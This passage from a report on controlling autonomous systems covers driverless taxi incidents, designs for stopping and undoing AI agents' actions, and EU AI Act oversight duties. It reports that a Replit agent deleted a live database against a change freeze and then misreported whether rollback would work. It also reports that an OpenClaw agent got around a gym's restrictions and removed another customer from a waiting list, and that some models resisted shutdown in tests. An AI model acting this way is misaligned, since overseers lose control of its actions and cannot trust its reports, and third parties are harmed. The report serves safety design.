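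The software had classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact to reduce risk. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company's cars pulled over or stayed put depending on the type of collision, where the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. The software therefore selected a safe state based on a classification that was already wrong. A side camera had captured part of the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

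The investigation doesn't say why Cruise programmed its car to move so soon after a crash. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been responding to months of complaints about its cars blocking traffic. The car requested remote help but moved without waiting for an answer. Koopman argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by requiring a person's confirmation before the car moved after hitting a pedestrian.

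The woman survived with severe injuries. Cruise recalled 950 copies of the driving system and updated the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. The fix is narrow, because staying still after the impact would not have prevented the impact.

Cruise estimated that the fault could cause further collisions with a risk of serious injury, one every 10 million to 100 million miles. In a fleet the size of Waymo's, which now drives more than 4 million miles a week, a fault with the same rate would cause such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

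The taxi began dragging the woman almost two seconds after hitting her, so a recorder that stops a quarter of a second after an impact would have missed it. Cruise had a longer video, but its first two reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits on October 24.

### What a remote helper may authorise

Remote helpers usually don't drive the car. At Waymo, the largest US operator, they respond to requests from the car's software, which can reject their advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents may remotely move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers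 in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress it had never used this power in on-road operations in the US.

Other companies give helpers more authority. Tesla's helpers can take control and drive the car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The office surveyed seven companies, and all of them refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene.

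Delay limits what remote helpers can do. Waymo's signals take about 250 milliseconds to reach its helpers abroad and, presumably, as long to return. At 15 m/s, a taxi travels 7.5 m in that half second, and farther while the helper looks and thinks. Remote assistance is therefore useful to a car that has stopped or has time to spare, but it can't replace an on-board backup in an emergency. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars seek a minimal risk condition if the connection fails or becomes too slow, but this works only if the car can find one without help.

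The companies also claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But the report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a helper. This weakness is hard to remove because a car requests help when its software can't interpret the scene well enough, and the same software may be unable to recognise a wrong answer. The car can reject advice to drive into a wall that its sensors detect, but if it asks whether a bus is loading children, it has to depend on the helper.

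### Waymo during the power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation from a human helper that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that the checks had worked in smaller outages. During this outage, requests came faster than helpers could answer them.

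*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the fullest account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to move it. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo counts 62 cars that its own staff or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that emergency crews moved. The city found at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved Waymo cars.

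Waymo suspended the service at 5.55 p.m., but refusing new passengers did not clear the cars already stuck in the road, and reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

If all 829 cars requested help at once, each answer took a minute and all 70 helpers were free, the last car would wait about 12 minutes. With only 20 helpers free, it would wait over 40 minutes, and it might need help again at the next dark traffic light. Smith suspects that poor management of the queue can make delays longer. He noticed that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so a helper who answered requests strictly in order might help a car that another car was still blocking.

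One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo blocked its route, and a public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it spent on hold. SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the power cut.

Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). That seems only partly right to me, because the software's rule about when to request confirmation created the queue. Waymo has since changed how it applies the rule. In a regional outage, it can now tell the whole fleet how to treat dark traffic lights, so cars don't have to request confirmation at each one, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*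 (2026).

This should work better than hiring enough helpers for the worst day of the year, because it reduces demand for help just when the queue would grow. But it also removes a human check from many crossings at once, and a mistaken instruction would affect every car that receives it. If the outage also cuts the connection to the cars, they need a rule they can follow on their own, such as finding a legal parking space before the next dark junction.

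### Blocking emergency crews

On July 8, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless cars about the wider problem. Over several months it had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA didn't name any company in the letter or say how many incidents there were. In one known case, on March 1 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

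During the San Francisco power cut, the city dispatched firefighters to a fire at 5.32 p.m. It messaged driverless car companies at 5.32 and 5.37, telling them to avoid the area, but a Waymo blocked another fire unit on its way there. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5.43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Firefighters who meet a stationary driverless car first try hand signals, then the car's speaker and microphone. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they can hand control to a firefighter. Each step needs a crew member to spare, but NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, points out in Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that crews don't bring extra people to drive cars away.

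Whether a stopped car should stay where it is depends on the situation. Cruise's taxi should have stayed still because a person was trapped underneath, whereas a Waymo in front of an ambulance should move. A car could normally stay put after any collision that might involve a person and otherwise clear the lane for emergency vehicles, but its software would need to tell the two situations apart. When it can't, someone has to be quickly reachable by phone.

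California gave companies until July 1, 2026, to meet a requirement that they connect emergency crews to a human operator within 30 seconds. San Francisco's emergency officials also want their warnings to go directly into Waymo's software, so that cars stay out of emergency areas. This would temporarily limit where the cars may drive, and it seems more promising than clearing them away afterwards. At a hearing in March, Waymo would not commit to it. In its letter, NHTSA called for meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. The agency is also working on standards for how driverless cars behave.

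### What crash counts leave out

Driverless taxis have a good record on ordinary crashes. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, according to an opinion piece in Streetsblog. Waymo itself reports 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco. The first figure is more persuasive because the institute is independent of Waymo, but both suggest that replacing human drivers could prevent many injuries.

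Neither figure counts an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late, because a delay is not a crash. Ordinary crashes are also spread over many days and places, while stoppages can cluster in a disaster, when clear roads matter most. A fleet could therefore be safer than human drivers in most weeks but still increase the number of deaths in an earthquake.

Nobody has published an estimate that puts both kinds of harm on the same scale. Such an estimate would require data on where the cars stopped, for how long and what they blocked. Waymo gave California's regulator detailed reports on the stops during the power cut but claimed confidentiality, so San Francisco could not see where each stop happened or how long it lasted.

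## Stopping software agents and repairing what they did

Switching off the purchasing agent does little harm in itself, but the agent may be running in several places at once, the bank may already have accepted some of its requests, and stopping the agent can leave a job half done. The company needs a way to stop everything the agent has started and to repair what it did before the stop.

### What a stop command has to do

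A company should decide in advance whether a buyer who notices strange payments may stop the purchasing agent herself or has to find the manager first. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) starts from a simpler case, the red button on an escalator, which anyone may press but people sometimes don't. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause can also injure people. Stopping the purchasing agent by mistake only delays some orders, so the company can let any buyer stop it and let only the manager restart it.

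A complete stop would then take five steps.

1. The payment system refuses every new request from the agent's identity.
2. The authorisation server withdraws the agent's grant and every token derived from it, including those of sub-agents.
3. The software that hosts the agent halts its processes, those of its sub-agents and any scheduled job that would start them again.
4. The buyer lists the payments the bank has already accepted and asks the bank to cancel them.
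5. The buyer confirms that the agent has stopped.

Refusing payments comes first because it works even if someone has forgotten to stop a process. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a "kill switch" that the parties agree on by contract, notes that stopping an agent may require separate action on each of its sub-agents. Its remedy is to make revoking a credential also cancel every credential derived from it. This would miss any credential the agent obtained some other way, such as a stored company card.

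An operator can halt an agent's processes without destroying them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a range of interventions, from slowing an agent down, to pausing and isolating it, to terminating it. If the agent is paused, investigators can still examine its working memory. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation.

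Payments already sent are harder to stop. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that check authority when they accept a request from those that check it when they carry the request out. If the bank checks only when it accepts a request, payments it has already accepted will go ahead unless it offers a way to cancel them.

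To check that the agent has stopped, the buyer can have someone submit a $1 payment under its identity, which the payment system should refuse. An hour later, she can compare the bank's transactions with her list of accepted payments. Both checks are more reliable than a message from the agent saying it has stopped.

A stop can also affect more users or systems than intended. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access returned only on July 1. Similarly, if the purchasing agent shared an identity with its company's other agents, a buyer could not stop it without stopping them all.

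Stops seem to be rare in practice. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop would have been possible, agents mostly lacked the technical means for it, while for informational and economic harms the missing means were mostly legal or institutional. These figures are rough because language models did the classifying.

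### Three ways to trigger a stop

A manual kill switch works only after somebody notices a problem. Without the rolling budget, the company could lose $65,000 before the switch took effect.

If an agent's permission lapses unless a person renews it, the agent stops by default. The 15-minute token doesn't work this way, because the agent's own software renews it. If the manager instead had to renew the permission every two hours, and read the list of payments each time, a theft could last at most two hours, or 40 payments worth $20,000. But if she renewed it out of habit, the lapse would protect the company only against an agent that everybody had forgotten.

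A circuit breaker automatically suspends the agent when a measured quantity crosses a limit. The agent normally spends about $500 an hour during an eight-hour day, so the company might set the limit at $2,000 in any hour. An attacker could make four payments of $500 within an hour, and the fifth would trip the breaker. The breaker keeps the agent halted until a person restarts it, whereas the budget lets payments resume as old ones drop out of the 24-hour total.

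| Trigger | When it fails open | Most an attacker could take, without the budget | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual kill switch | Nobody notices, or nobody knows who may use it | $65,000 | A buyer misreads a genuine order |
| Grant renewed every 2 hours | The manager renews without looking, or software renews for her | $20,000 | The manager is in a meeting |
| Breaker at $2,000 an hour | The total is late or wrong, or the attacker stays below the limit | $2,000 before the first halt | An unusually busy morning |

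The attacker could take $1,900 an hour without tripping the breaker, though the $5,000 budget would stop him in the third hour. Staff can also undo a halt too easily, as OpenAI did when it resumed testing shortly before the attack on Hugging Face peaked.

Whether the breaker is worth its false alarms depends on how often thefts happen and how soon buyers would notice them. If it wrongly halts the agent once a month, and each halt costs $200 in late orders and a buyer's time, the false alarms cost $2,400 a year. A theft that nobody noticed for three days would cost $15,000 under the budget alone and $2,000 with the breaker, a saving of $13,000. The breaker would then pay for itself if such a theft happened about once every five years. If buyers would notice within a day anyway, the breaker would save only $3,000 per theft, and a theft would have to happen every 15 months for it to break even.

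Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades. According to Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, standardised them after the crash of 1987. US trading now generally pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pauses again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%, so a false alarm at 7% only delays trading. China's version, introduced in January 2016, paused trading at 5% and ended it for the day at 7%. It closed the markets on two of its first four trading days before the Chinese regulator suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt, so a limit set too close to ordinary movements can cause the fall that triggers it.

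### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it took 45 minutes to stop a faulty order router (SEC, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). The router had no AI model in it, but Knight's controls would have failed in the same way with an agent.

A technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled an order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code. The server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

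From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. After the opening, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that large positions were building up. The screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. If staff had disconnected the router first, Knight would have lost some customer orders, but they would have had time to find the fault.

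Knight's unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to the router, so nothing blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, built up at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a linked limit could have halted the router within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

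The exchanges' market-wide circuit breakers didn't help, because they respond to a fall in the whole market. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, some up and some down.

The SEC found that Knight had violated the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that keep the whole firm's orders within preset capital limits and prevent erroneous or duplicate orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

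### A payment interrupted halfway

Suppose someone halts the purchasing agent just after the bank has paid the paper supplier $480, but before the company's software has recorded the outcome. The decision record shows an allowed payment with no result. After a restart, the agent may see the invoice as unpaid and pay it again. The policy check might not catch this, because a second payment would bring the day's total from $4,380 to $4,860, still within the budget.

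Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, demonstrated a double payment of this kind in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. LangGraph regularly saves an agent's progress at checkpoints. When it resumes from one, it repeats every later step, including tool calls, but this doesn't undo the payment the bank has already made. They then examined 347 benchmark tasks on each of five agent systems and found that recovery faults were common in all five, though the kinds differed. In another example, an agent removes malware from a program, scans the clean version and records a pass. If the software then restores the old files but keeps the agent's memory, the agent may release the infected program as safe.

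The usual protection against paying twice is a unique request number, which programmers call an idempotency key. It works as follows.

1. Before paying, the company's software creates a number for the payment of invoice 7731 and saves it.
2. The software sends the number with the payment request.
3. The payment system makes the payment and stores the number with the result, as one indivisible step.
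4. After a restart, the software repeats the request with the same number. The payment system recognises the number and returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

The LLM should not choose the number, because after a restart it might choose a different one for the same payment. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns against relying on identifiers that come only from the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) instead calculates the number from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time period. If the software recalculates the number after a restart, a retry in the next time period would get a new number and could pay twice, while two genuine orders for the same $95 toner in one period would share a number, so the second would disappear. When there is an invoice, basing the number on it avoids both problems.

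The receiving service also has to recognize repeated request numbers. Zhu and colleagues point out that services may store a number only for a limited time, so a retry after it expires is no longer safe. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one draft protocol could charge a session twice if a response was lost. Another protocol required request numbers in one of its interfaces but left them optional in another, where a replay could repeat both the payment and the order.

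Without a request number, the software can ask the bank whether the payment went through. If the bank has no record of it, the payment may have failed or may still be on its way. The software then has to either wait until the bank can rule out a late payment or pass the case to a buyer.

Zhu and colleagues tested ways of choosing between waiting, asking, retrying, undoing a step and handing over to a person. In 37 simulated cases, a planner that looked several steps ahead and three simpler methods each achieved 28 confirmed completions. LLMs did much worse when given only the evidence, with 9 confirmed completions in 58 trials, compared with 30 when they also received the planner's advice. All the methods had a list of the possible failures in advance, which a real company would not have. Still, the results favour leaving this kind of recovery to ordinary software.

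### Undoing an action that has finished

A request number prevents a duplicate payment but can't reverse a wrong one. Three techniques can help with mistakes the agent has made or is about to make.

A snapshot is a saved copy of files or data that the company can restore later. Restoring one is simple and doesn't require anyone to work out what the agent did. But it discards legitimate changes made since the snapshot, and it doesn't reverse anything that happened outside the restored data. If the company restored its payment database to 10:40 on November 3, the record of the $480 payment at 10:42 would disappear, but the supplier would still have the money. The rolling total would also drop back to $3,900, which would let the agent spend the same $480 of its budget again.

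Staging holds back an agent's changes until the software or a person commits them together. In *Cordon* (2026), changes to local data remain reversible, and external effects such as emails wait until the software has validated the whole task. If somebody halts the agent before then, the software can discard everything. However, the agent can't use the result of an action that is still waiting, such as a supplier's confirmation of an order.

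A compensating action offsets an earlier action that can't simply be erased. The computer scientists Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the method for databases in 1987. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, they split a long transaction into smaller ones and gave each an operation that undoes it. They called the whole sequence a saga. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the completed steps and C₁, C₂ and C₃ the operations that undo them, a saga that fails after the third step runs as

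T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

For a purchase, the agent might reserve $480 of its budget, place the order and pay. To undo this, the software requests a refund, cancels the order and finally releases the reservation. If it released the reservation first, the agent could spend the $480 again before the refund arrived.

Some actions have no good compensating action.

| What the agent did | Compensating action | What may remain |
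|---|---|---|
| Ordered paper that has not shipped | Cancel the order | The supplier knows about the order |
| Paid a regular supplier by mistake | Ask for a refund | The loss, until the supplier agrees to repay it |
| Paid a fraudster | Ask the bank to recall the payment | Probably the whole loss |
| Changed a supplier's bank details | Restore the old details | Any payments made in between |
| Emailed a confidential contract to an outsider | None | The outsider knows what it says |

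*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable ones beforehand, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last kind. This would give the company another reason to have a person approve any email that contains a contract. (A leaked password is a partial exception, because the company can replace it and make the old one useless.)

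Stopping the agent completely can make its work harder to repair, because this revokes the credentials it would need to cancel an order or request a refund. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back an agent's actions, and none tested whether software could undo outside effects after the agent's authority had lapsed. The company could give a separate repair program its own identity, with permission to cancel orders and request refunds but not to pay anyone. Compensating actions can also fail or time out, so they need request numbers and records too.

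### GoEX and its successors

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed one of the early undo systems for LLM agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the proposed action, which may be code they can't follow. GoEX therefore lets the agent act first and lets the user reverse the result.

For requests to online services, GoEX looks up the matching undo operation in a table. If it finds none, an LLM writes one, and the system records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues say this lets the LLM be wrong at most once for each type of request. One failed undo is tolerable for an office chat message but not for a $20,000 payment. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions listed there.

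GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. In the first, an LLM writes a command that reverses the original change, and GoEX tests both commands on a small imitation of the database. Other users can keep working, but the reversal may do something unexpected. In the second, the database holds the change open until the user accepts or rejects it. This guarantees a clean reversal, but it is slower and can make other users wait. For files, GoEX can keep earlier versions with Git, a program developers use to track changes.

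Patil and colleagues acknowledge that some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. For these, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting which services the agent can reach. It uses a crude method, searching the user's request for the name of a service and releasing only that service's credentials. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure how often GoEX's undo operations succeed.

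Later systems focus on tasks with many steps. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. It stores the inputs, outputs and context of each step, so that it can reverse a step even if the agent that took it is no longer available. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* argues that SagaLLM still relies on an LLM to find the inputs for its compensating actions, and that the LLM may invent them. STRATUS, which *POLAR* (2026) describes, keeps a list of executed actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them when a measure of severity indicates that it should. Working from a list makes invented inputs less likely, but undoing still fails when an action has no inverse.

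### A deleted database and a gym's waiting list

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company whose platform builds software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent later reported that it had ignored an instruction not to proceed without human approval.

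The freeze evidently existed only as an instruction to the model, because the agent could still write to the live database. Limiting the agent's permissions to a test copy would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive announced afterwards that the company was automatically separating development and live databases, improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

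The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried it and recovered the data. An agent's account of what it can undo is therefore no more reliable than its account of what it did, and a company should test its recovery procedure before an emergency. Rollback also has side effects. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, it reverts the user's edits as well as the AI's, along with database changes and the conversation.

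The agent in the gym-booking case, which ABC News in Australia reported on August 10, 2026, could not undo what it had done. A man identified only as Andrew had asked his AI assistant, which ran on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, to book his morning classes. Information Age reports that the agent found a way around the gym's restrictions and booked classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent tested a possible method on the real list, removing the customer in first place and moving Andrew from fourth to third. When he asked it to reverse this, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back".

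The main missing control was in the gym's booking software, which reportedly didn't check whether a user had authority to cancel someone else's booking. It apparently accepted the removal but not the reversal, so the agent could do harm that it couldn't repair. Limiting the agent to changing Andrew's own bookings would also have blocked the removal, as would a requirement to identify a working undo operation before the test. Patil and colleagues suggest that services offer "dry runs", which show what a request would do without carrying it out. A dry run would have answered Andrew's question without affecting anyone.

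The story is based largely on Andrew's account and his conversation with the agent. Many readers were sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate took the report seriously enough to publish a notice the next day (ASD, 2026). It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to keep a person involved where a task might affect other users. Neither account mentions whether the removed customer got the place back.

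## What law and official guidance require

Few laws yet require a company to cap its AI purchasing agent's payments, record the agent's decisions or be able to stop it. Most of the rules that already bind operators are specific to an industry, such as share trading or driving. The European Union's AI Act contains broader duties, but those on logging, oversight and robustness don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and then only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Singapore, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency and the six cyber security agencies behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* have published guidance specifically for agents, but it isn't legally binding.

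| Duty | Binding now (examples) | Adopted, not yet fully in effect | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit authority | US brokers must keep their orders within preset capital limits | The AI Act's articles on high-risk systems have no explicit rule of least privilege | Six agencies: least privilege, checked at every request |
| Keep records | New cars in the EU must have event data recorders | AI Act: automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Australia: reasoning logs that people can audit |
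| Allow intervention | California: emergency crews must reach a human operator within 30 seconds | AI Act: trained overseers and a way to halt the system | Six agencies: human approval before high-impact actions |
| Fail safely | US exchanges pause trading after a 7% fall | AI Act: resilience to faults, with fail-safe plans as an option | Six agencies: stop and ask a person when unsure |

### Which agents the EU counts as high-risk

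The AI Act mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system, but an agent's autonomy doesn't determine whether it is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that AI can be classified as high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second applies to AI whose intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list covers areas including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

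Buying office supplies falls under neither route, so the purchasing agent isn't high-risk, however much it spends. An agent that ranks job applicants for the same company normally would be, even if it can only produce the ranking. EU vehicle-approval law governs the driverless taxi, and the Act leaves it to that law to incorporate the high-risk requirements, so the Act's articles on logging and oversight don't apply to the taxi directly.

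A system's intended purpose is the one its provider describes. (In the Act, the provider develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it.) General-purpose agents are therefore hard to classify. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Forbidding the ranking of job applicants in the terms of service doesn't exclude that use if the advertising shows the agent doing it. A vendor whose sales material promises to automate any office task could therefore make its agent high-risk.

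A deployer also takes on the provider's obligations if it changes an agent's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a company would take on these obligations if it bought an agent for purchasing and then set it to rank job applicants.

Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk rules either. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), when agents supply data to a system that makes decisions, the guidelines classify them all as one system. A sub-agent that only collects applicants' work histories would count as part of the hiring system. Adding a human approver seems unlikely to remove the high-risk label, because Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* describes human oversight as a requirement for systems already in that category.

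Some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on May 19 and took comments until July 23. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* puts adoption of the final version at the end of 2026. The final version won't be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

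### Logs and who keeps them

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties were due to start for systems on the Annex III list. Those systems now have until December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. The date for AI in regulated products moves back a year, to August 2, 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* shows both dates for the logging duty.

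Some older systems may remain exempt for longer. According to the draft guidelines, the Act covers systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. A provider may replace an agent's LLM several times a year, and the guidelines' general principles don't specify whether a new model counts as such a change.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale or to the deployer's monitoring in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. These systems' logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the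 people who verified the result.

For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A hiring agent's log might record every ranking and its time, but omit the rule version and the authority the agent relied on. It is debatable whether such a log would be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy the article when people and AI systems work together. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised, and that such logs show neither. The duty doesn't yet apply, so no court can have tested this reading.

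Article 12 also doesn't mention protection against tampering. A provider could store the log in an ordinary file that the agent can edit and still have recorded every event. The broader cybersecurity duty in Article 15 might rule this out, but it doesn't prescribe hashes, outside copies or separate storage.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a vendor hosts a hiring agent, the vendor may hold the model's outputs while the employer holds its managers' decisions. Neither article requires a common identifier, so an investigator might have to match the two sets by hand.

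If the rule covered the purchasing agent, six months would be a short retention period. A supplier might discover a fraud in the eighth month, when the company could already have deleted the evidence. Article 26 is also subject to data protection law, which may require the deployer to delete personal data sooner.

### Oversight and robustness in the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse its outputs, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. These abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate", which gives the provider some latitude. The degree of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

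Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't require anyone to measure whether awareness helps, so a deployer could give its staff an hour's training on automation bias and never check whether they still catch mistakes. Anthropic's test with planted commands suggests that attention can fade within a single session.

For remote biometric identification, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work. The requirement is much closer to an approval rule for the purchasing agent than the rest of Article 14 is, because it blocks a particular action until people have confirmed the facts.

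Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, starting with the provider. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law.

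Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from dealing with people or other systems. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their behavior by exploiting weaknesses, which seems to include prompt injection. Backup or fail-safe plans are only one way a provider may achieve robustness. The explanatory text in DATUREX's *Recital 75* describes such plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation after certain anomalies or when it leaves predetermined boundaries.

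Making fail-safe plans optional avoids requiring a stop where stopping is dangerous, but it leaves the provider with no explicit duty to name the safe state that the stop button in Article 14 is meant to reach. If a hiring agent halts on the day of a deadline, 200 applicants might be left without an answer, so the provider ought to decide beforehand whether a person takes over the queue. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also find legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

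### The six agencies' advice

The six agencies published their guidance for governments, critical infrastructure and industry on May 1, 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort the risks into five groups and arrange the controls by stage, from design to operation. The table below pairs some of the controls with the risks they mainly address.

| Risk group | Example in the guidance | Controls that bear on it |
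|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings instead of only its user's | Narrow permissions, temporary credentials, a separate identity for each agent |
| Design and configuration | An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on in a customer-support system and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds | Fresh checks at every request, separation between agents |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts | Explicit "do-not-do" rules, tests for loopholes, comparison of current goals with approved ones |
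| Structural | Agents keep replanning and handing over vague tasks until the system runs short of resources, then accept one another's invented outputs | Limits on resource use, isolation, a list of approved tools |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment and nobody can tell which one caused it | Unified logs, a named owner for the risk |

Several of the agencies' recommendations would change how the purchasing agent works. They recommend that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the purchasing agent suddenly started using many new suppliers, the software might lower its $500 cap before any buyer had read the alert. The agencies also recommend separate roles for agents that coordinate, agents that read and agents that act. They advise introducing agents in phases, giving them more access and autonomy as results justify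 it and withdrawing both after failures.

The guidance suggests that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement between agents seems a weak safeguard if they share a model or read the same poisoned invoice. The guidance also warns that one compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms. A second agent is more useful if it checks different evidence, such as the warehouse's delivery records.

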